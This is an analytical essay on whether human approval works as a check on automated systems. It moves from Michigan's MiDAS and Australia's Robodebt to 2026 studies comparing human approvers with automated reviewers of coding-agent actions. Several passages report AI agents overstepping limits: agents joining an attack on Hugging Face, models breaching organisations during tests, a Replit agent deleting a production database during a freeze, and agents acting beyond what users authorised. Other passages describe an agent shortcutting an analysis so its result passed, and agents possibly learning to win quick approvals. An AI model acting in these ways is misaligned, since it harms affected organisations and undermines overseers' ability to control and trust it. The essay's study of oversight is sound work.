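Governments have taken people out of decisions about public benefits and later counted the mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013 and let it decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015. MiDAS followed set rules and didn't adapt. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It automatically found intentional fraud if the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if they indicated elsewhere on the form that they hadn't meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times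 the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages from people who didn't pay.

A fraud finding depended on intent, and MiDAS had no programming that could assess intent. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings made with and without staff:

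| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher error rate for the computer, 93%, is often quoted, but it comes from an earlier, partial review reported by the Associated Press (2017).

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators did more than approve, but it doesn't measure how much they added. The agency didn't assign cases at random, and the ones it referred to investigators may have been different to begin with. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the state, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

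"Staff involvement" could also mean very little human judgment. Employees opened both fraud cases against Khadija Cole, a plaintiff, but the software then moved each from pending to closed within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the cases of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log attributed those decisions to the software, which had closed the cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. When employees did decide cases themselves, they used the same decision rules as MiDAS, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud either way.

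The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain why findings with staff involvement failed so often. About halfway through its review of those cases, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the next seven would therefore appear to have earned wages in all 13 weeks. The agency's notice to Cole listed wages of $733.45 for each of 13 weeks.

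The averaging errors came from a bad rule, and staff didn't prevent them because they applied the rule too. Without those cases, roughly 1,900 reversals remain among 9,500 findings, or one in five, which is still a poor record for accusations of fraud, though far below 85%. In a further 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it considered information that had arrived after the original decision. A person might have prevented those errors before anyone received a penalty by phoning the claimant or waiting for the post, but not by merely confirming the computer's finding.

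Some staff had apparently been exercising judgement before MiDAS. A consulting company, CSG, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. Those employees may have let real fraud pass, but they may also have asked whether a confused claimant had meant to cheat, which MiDAS couldn't do. CSG recommended that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software.

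Grant Bauserman's right to question a decision did not stop Michigan's unemployment agency from acting on it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare its findings void until September 2015, after reviewing what he had sent, and it later returned the money. The court held that he and others in his position could seek damages from the state.

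It was harder to hold individuals responsible for MiDAS. The company that built it and CSG, which managed the project, both argued that only the agency was responsible, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the case against them continue. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. Officials wrote the rules, contractors turned them into software, and managers oversaw the work. Ten years after MiDAS began, courts were still deciding which of them could be held liable.

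### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme also depended on averaging, but there it replaced enquiries staff had previously made. The Royal Commission, set up in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, traces the scheme to a 2015 budget measure for recovering supposed welfare overpayments.

The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients reported with their tax records. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year staff investigated about 20,000 files, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay details.

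Under Robodebt, the department sent automatic notices that left recipients to explain a discrepancy in their reported income themselves. If they didn't supply the details, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what they had earned in each one. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, averaging would give $1,000 for every fortnight and make 13 accurate reports look false. Former recipients had to agree to repay, and those who didn't respond could face debt collectors.

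In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government cites evidence of 681,292 reviews from early 2017. The scheme ended in 2020, so that is around 200,000 a year, ten times the earlier 20,000. The increase changed who received notices. When officers could handle only 20,000 files a year, they picked the likeliest overpayments. A programme ten times the size had to include many people against whom the evidence was weaker. Even if the reviews had been as careful as before, a larger share would probably have concerned people who owed nothing.

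The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes the commission's description of it as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Requiring an officer to sign each letter wouldn't have fixed the rule, because averaging someone's income by hand would have produced the same wrong debt. But the department relied on averaging largely because it no longer collected the pay records that officers used to ask for. Ending those enquiries was therefore a large part of why the bad rule became necessary, unlike in Michigan, where many findings failed because staff applied a bad rule.

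According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. This is a prime minister describing his political opponents, but if he is broadly right, it supports prior approval over outside monitoring. An officer who has to approve a debt notice can hold it back until the evidence arrives, while a public servant who complains about automatic notices depends on someone more senior to stop them.

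### Agents outside their scope

An AI agent can choose among many kinds of action, whereas MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules to one kind of decision. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents working without step-by-step approval had reached real systems outside their assigned scope. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

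Most of these agents were being tested and weren't products from which a company had removed human approval. The incidents therefore can't show how many harmful actions approval prompts would have stopped, and nobody could have read every step that 1,200 agents took. Better isolation of the tests seems a more practical remedy. The incidents do support the concern about harm that can't be undone, since the organisations affected had no part in deciding how much supervision the agents received. Li, Liu and colleagues mention an incident closer to everyday use. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database without authorisation during a freeze on changes.

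### Would people have approved anyway?

Critics of prior approval reply that the person would usually have said yes. Michigan's averaging cases support this. Review adds little when the reviewer sees the same information as the software and has to apply the same rule. A reviewer who signs without the evidence, time or power to refuse may mainly serve as someone to blame. Most approval prompts for coding agents are probably closer to this kind of review than to an investigation, because a developer who allows a test command has read one line and made no enquiries.

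Bringing people back doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later prohibited findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. Yet the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported that administrative judges reversed or modified its decisions in 41% of the cases before them in the year to September 2016. That is a high rate for an agency that had put its staff back in charge of fraud findings, but it is weak evidence of their overall accuracy, because people appeal decisions they think are wrong and the figure isn't limited to fraud.

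The reply fails when approval was only the last part of the job. Australian compliance officers chose which files to open and sought an explanation before they decided anything. A record of only their final decisions might have suggested that they nearly always agreed with the computer. A designer who counts only approvals in the refund shop could overlook the same kind of work. The clerk who approved 100 refunds in a row may have telephoned five customers first, and may have told the manager that one batch of kettles kept breaking. Software that takes over the approvals won't call customers or report faulty batches unless somebody builds it to.

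Staff also limit how quickly a bad rule causes harm. An officer who needs an hour for each case will issue far fewer wrong debts before the first complaints arrive than software that closes cases overnight. This alone is a weak reason to employ a reviewer, because a daily cap on automatic decisions would do the same for less money. But managers of a programme meant to recover more money have little reason to set one.

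Both schemes failed even though people had approved the rules before the software acted. Officials in Michigan and Australia made a bad decision when they chose averaging, but courts and a royal commission could ask them to justify it. An adaptive system that rewrites its own thresholds could arrive at an equally bad rule without anyone having chosen it.

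## The case that human approval is often only nominal

Michigan's consultants wanted an examiner to review MiDAS's fraud findings, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree. People who hold the third view think many human approvals work this way, with the person involved badly placed to change anything. They object to treating such approvals as a safeguard, but also to quietly dropping them, because removing a check that didn't work doesn't make a flawed system safer. They want whoever runs the system to show that its checks catch mistakes or, failing that, to find other protections or not use the system.

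### When the result looks right

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call oversight nominal when a pause button, approval prompt or progress report gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions a person needs to act on it. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing coding agents on routine laboratory work. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. When they checked its steps, they found that it had used the data from only one fly, which happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

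Anyone asked to approve only the result would probably have done so, because the numbers were acceptable. But the same shortcut could give a wrong answer with the next group of flies. To catch the shortcut, somebody had to read the record of the run, and such records can be long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to find which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading that log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

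In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders gave people ways to intervene and sometimes to control the agent, but did less to help them understand and observe it. This was partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

A usable account can be short. For another task, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so he could see at a glance that something was wrong if the two lines didn't move in opposition. The plot could miss an indexing error, though. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that overlooked the difference when moving data between them could attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible plot.

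These cases show that even an expert's check depends heavily on what the expert can inspect. They come from one laboratory, and we can't infer from them how often reviewers miss such errors.

### What policies ask of people

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a broader case. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for people to oversee algorithms, and found three approaches:

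| What the policy emphasises | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made solely by software | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion to override the software | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients either rarely help or are very hard to achieve |

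Green first concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do override risk-scoring software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against the evidence, persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some experiments they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

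Green also cites a counterexample, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Much of the research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer often can't tell at the time that a prediction is wrong, whereas a command that deletes a customer database is easier to recognise as a mistake. Green's findings are therefore a reason to test people who approve agents' actions, but they can't be used to predict how those people will score.

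Green's second conclusion is that requiring a human reviewer makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court considered COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness but let judges consult it in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular. Judges have no reason to consult the score if it may never change a sentence, and if it may, the court needed to decide whether the score was good enough to be used that way. Requiring judges to use their discretion doesn't settle that question.

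The court relied on human oversight to justify the use of COMPAS, a tool it distrusted. It is unclear whether the court would have banned COMPAS without that oversight, so it is also uncertain how many bad systems are adopted because they have a nominal reviewer.

### Proof before adoption

Green wants to move the burden of proof to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, it would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human check on it. He explicitly rejects simply removing human oversight.

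The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the software becomes, which is Green's view of facial recognition by police. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little judgment and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software should make most or all of the decisions, and too much human involvement could make them worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that they do better with the algorithm.

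Green would run those experiments first with ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking how staff use the algorithm, including when they override it.

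Under this standard, the refund shop would have to show that its clerk stops enough bad refunds when reviewing the agent's proposals. Pointing out that the clerk approves every payment wouldn't be enough. The shop also couldn't drop the clerk just because the approvals were a formality, since it would then need evidence that the agent was good enough alone. Green's proposal concerns high-stakes government decisions, and a full experiment would be excessive for $20 refunds. But a company that replaces human approval with an automated reviewer is making a claim about performance, and it can also be asked for evidence.

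### Who gets the blame

A nominal approval still leaves a record that somebody agreed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

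Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

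Green describes a similar response after Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and both press reports and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and that months of inquiry came before the publicity. Her study covers a few well-known accidents and addresses public perceptions rather than legal liability, but it still gives a reason to doubt that nominal approval is harmless. If an agent deletes a database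 after a developer has clicked "Yes" for the hundredth time that day, the log will show that the developer consented but not that there were 99 earlier prompts.

### Skills that monitoring doesn't exercise

Much of Green's evidence concerns how well people check a system at a given moment. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why they may get worse at it. Writing mainly about industrial control rooms, she noted that designers may automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

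Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also lack the knowledge to judge the computer's decisions. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff are poorly placed to tell when it is wrong.

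Taking over from an automatic system is difficult because unused skills decay. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the process swings back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Someone who steps in also needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The most successful automatic systems rarely need anybody to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

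Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had gained by running the process manually, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Experienced Claude Code users may have a similar advantage if they learned to program without an agent, and the next generation of users may not share it.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which Elish also examines, is an often-cited example of a failed takeover. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. One of them raised the aircraft's nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The two younger pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, which pilots monitor more than they steer.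 But the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and the stall warning returned whenever a pilot began to correct the stall. We can't tell from one accident how much was due to lost practice and how much to bad design. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than its user can review them, while the user is also trying to get a job done. The user starts taking shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to recognise when the agent has done it badly.

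Adaptive systems may create a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would win more quick approvals.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, developers' own accounts of boredom, and early brain measurements that found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were using a model to do the work, not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone catches mistakes. The evidence that people lose skills they stop using is better than the evidence that supervision itself erodes those skills. A clerk who supervised the agent but still handled some refunds alone might therefore keep the necessary skills.

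Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, which translate easily to the refund shop:

- **Recording one's own view first.** The clerk reads the complaint and writes down a decision before seeing the agent's proposal. This keeps the proposal from anchoring the clerk's judgment and leaves a record of how often the two agree.
- **Reviewing work in batches.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it together. Twenty refunds for the same kettle might reveal a fault, or a fraud, that no single prompt would show. The payments would have to wait for the review, or the clerk would learn of mistakes only after the money had gone.
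- **Rotation.** Staff switch between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of one task, and share long periods of supervision.
- **Practice without the system.** The clerk regularly does the job alone, perhaps handling every refund unaided on one day a month. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion, that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator.

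They would also plant errors, remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and watch for signs of fading attention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that monitoring attention is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

Recording a view first has some direct support, since Green cites experiments in which it improved decisions people made with algorithms. Mitchell and colleagues propose the full set and call for others to evaluate it.

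### Handing control back

Engineers have tested a related idea called adaptive automation, in which software changes how much of a task it performs during the work. It takes on more when the operator is overloaded and can return tasks when work is light, to prevent boredom and loss of skill. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 articles on it, mostly about cars and aircraft. Researchers measured task performance, workload and situation awareness, meaning how well operators understood what was going on. They measured workload with questionnaires and with signals such as heart and brain activity.

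Overall performance tended to be better when the software set the level of automation, but operators tended to have better situation awareness and keep more of their manual skill when they set it themselves. One reviewed article (Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that neither arrangement both achieved the best performance and maintained awareness. More automation helped people find faults that the designers had anticipated, but slowed them down in new situations and when the automation itself failed. Frequent changes of control could also disrupt the operator's work.

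O'Hara and Higgins (2020) were more positive in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also found limited evidence that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, which is the closest these reviews come to showing that monitoring improves.

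The findings apply only partly to AI agents. Adaptive automation usually shifts control in response to a trigger such as high workload or poor performance, so studies of it don't test regular practice meant to preserve skill. Driving a car also differs from judging whether an agent has understood its instructions. Still, the research shows a gap in the refund agent's design. The agent's limit only goes up, so the clerk sees fewer and fewer cases. The older kind of adaptive system would also return some small refunds to the clerk on a quiet day.

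### Adaptation, tools and friction

Critics reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long and changing plan. This is a reasonable argument that the task is difficult, but it isn't evidence of how people change. Their data on boredom and brain activity cover only early effects, which may not last. They also claim that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, but this is largely a prediction. The critics have little firm evidence either, because Anthropic's figures on how often experienced users interrupt agents are ambiguous.

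Mitchell and colleagues have more data on whether better tools would suffice, since experiments have shown that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Those experiments are stronger evidence against explanations than against tools in general. The plot of a fly's legs was also a tool, and it helped because the researcher could check it against his own knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that no interface alone can fully cure the fatigue of long sessions. This is a judgment, and OpenAI's Auto-review gives some reason to doubt it because it removes nearly all interruptions.

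The objection that users dislike friction is harder to answer, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that early evidence supports it. People may prefer systems that let them rely too much on the machine. Many Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks, and they could just as easily skip a box that asks for their own view first. Employers can require such steps, but users who resent them may type anything to get past them. Unaided practice and rotation avoid part of this problem because they don't slow down each approval.

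### Whether people can still step in

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules on human oversight require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. A timed takeover trial could measure that ability in people who have used agents for a long time.

An employer might randomly assign developers to three groups for six months. The first would approve every risky action, the second would leave approvals to software, and the third would also leave approvals to software but work without the agent one day a month. Then, without warning, the agent would begin a damaging series of steps in a realistic copy of the company's systems. Researchers would record how long each developer took to notice the problem, how long they took to stop the agent, and whether they could repair the damage without its help. Testing everyone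 at the start as well would show whether their abilities had changed. The trial would need many participants, because people who have been surprised once will watch more closely the next time.

The measurements should assess stopping the system separately from repairing the problem. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight needs somebody who can stabilise it. The refund agent is easy to pause, but the shop would then need staff to judge 200 refunds a day and work out which earlier payments were wrong. A supervisor who found the pause button in seconds might be unable to do either.

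If the developers who approved every action did no better than those who left approvals to software, constant approval would be hard to defend as a way of keeping people ready to intervene. If they did better, but the group with monthly practice did equally well, employers could preserve the skill through monthly practice at much lower cost. If the approvers clearly did better than both other groups, that would count against the third view, because it would mean that routine approvals keep people capable even when most prompts are harmless.

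## Whether people or automated reviewers catch more harmful actions

Anthropic has tested whether people refuse a dangerous command when an approval prompt shows it to them, and how they compare with auto mode, its automated reviewer. The people did very badly. This is the strongest evidence so far for handing approvals to software, but Anthropic sells the software, and the test left out the cases in which a person should have the advantage. It also didn't test whether people can still step in after months of working with an agent, which would take a takeover trial.

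### One dangerous command per session

For the study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. They answered permission prompts while working on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

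The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
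| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to stop the six additional commands.

The testers refused six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). Assuming the sessions were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tries, so the testers and auto mode don't seem to fail independently in this sample. Perhaps both missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

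The testers added so little mainly because they refused so few actions, not because of that overlap. Even without the overlap, their sixteen refusals would have raised the combined rate only to 90.5%. Someone who caught 60% of what auto mode missed would have raised it to 95.6%, so the value of keeping a person alongside the software depends mostly on how carefully that person reads.

Approval fatigue accounts for part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Shorter sessions wouldn't have made the testers a good check, since even early in a session they approved about five in every six dangerous commands.

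Anthropic doesn't give a false-block rate for these sessions, and a catch rate means little without one, because software that refused everything would catch 100% of harmful actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that blocked nearly everything. In one test, an AI model stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but it correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because the model answered in a format the software couldn't read. The same reviewer let through only ten of 80 permitted requests.

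Auto mode performs far better than that. The closest available figure is from March, when an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions still has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if Gusto's sessions are about 26 actions long, false blocks alone could account for that 10%.

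### What the testers lacked

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, if anything. But they also knew that the environment wasn't theirs, and could reasonably assume that nothing they approved there would do any harm. A developer whose machine holds a week's unsaved work has more reason to read the approval prompt.

People may not review an agent's actions closely even when the stakes are high. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code often approve at least one type of action without close review. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These results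 are self-reported, and it is sensible to approve some routine actions at a glance.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which affects the comparison more. A developer who asks an agent to clean up old branches knows which branches they meant, while auto mode has to infer this from the conversation. The testers had little private knowledge of this kind, and they didn't need it to recognise a plainly dangerous command. The study therefore compared auto mode with people who lacked a developer's main advantage over it, on the sort of command that its block rules describe best.

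### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

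Both percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions. If the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even with equal numbers of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions there were in each mode or how many the pipeline flagged.

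Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. In manual mode, a person also didn't necessarily see the harmful command. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule that let almost any command run without a prompt. The comparison is much better evidence of how manual mode works in practice, including these rules, than of what people do when a prompt appears.

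Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped most or all of the attacks that outside testers devised for it, but gives no results for human reviewers facing the same attacks.

### When the danger depends on consent

Many harmful actions are harmful only because nobody authorised them. Anthropic's test from March 2026 ran auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user allowed. Auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick first filter missed only 6.6%, and the other missed actions were ones it had caught but the slower second check let through.

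In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), which the reviewer treated as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

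This 17% isn't comparable with the testers' 86%, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore contains none of the actions that everybody overlooked, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate for people. Attentive employees may still have refused some actions that auto mode would have allowed, which fits Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes in person.

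Automated review did much worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones. This was partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project folder, but even among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

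Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't consider the figures contradictory. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are presumably less common in ordinary work. Their test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the project it protects. Even so, versions of one product caught 89% of plainly dangerous commands and about 30% of ambiguous ones, so a buyer can learn very little from a catch rate without knowing the test cases behind it.

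Software can correctly judge whether an action is authorised when it is given the evidence. Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each of which keeps the operation the same and changes the evidence of permission. A refund, for example, might be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once the delegation has ended, so a reviewer can't pass by learning that refunds are risky. On the 160 test cases, half permitted and half forbidden, two of eight AI reviewers made no mistakes. Three others each allowed between six and 17 forbidden requests and refused between eight and 15 permitted ones. Another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests because it looks for harmful content, and a refund without permission contains none.

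Anthropic's reviewer wasn't among the eight. The cases were also easier to judge than those in a working session in one respect, because each came with a written policy and the relevant evidence. In a coding session, the evidence may be half a sentence that the user typed an hour earlier.

Some misses come from vague rules and may be easy to fix. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested AI reviewers on invented tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With only one-sentence definitions of the rules, one of the better models detected 89.3% of the hazards and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, the same model detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. Beno's company sells approval software, and AI models both wrote and labelled the cases. His rules also describe only what an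 action does, whereas Anthropic's rewording failed on whether the user had agreed to it.

### People and less obvious cases

When software struggles with unclear consent, it can ask the user, but the independent evidence on how well that works isn't encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

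People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, an AI reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in that group blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. If the AI reviewer had blocked all ten itself, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

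A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most chose "ask me" for most categories, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. This group blocked less overreach than people who reviewed every action, but felt just as much in control.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. People can consent to an action when asked to approve it, but Yan's scoring still counts the approval as a failure if the original request didn't include the action. The participants earned $10 for a short session in which no real money or messages were at risk.

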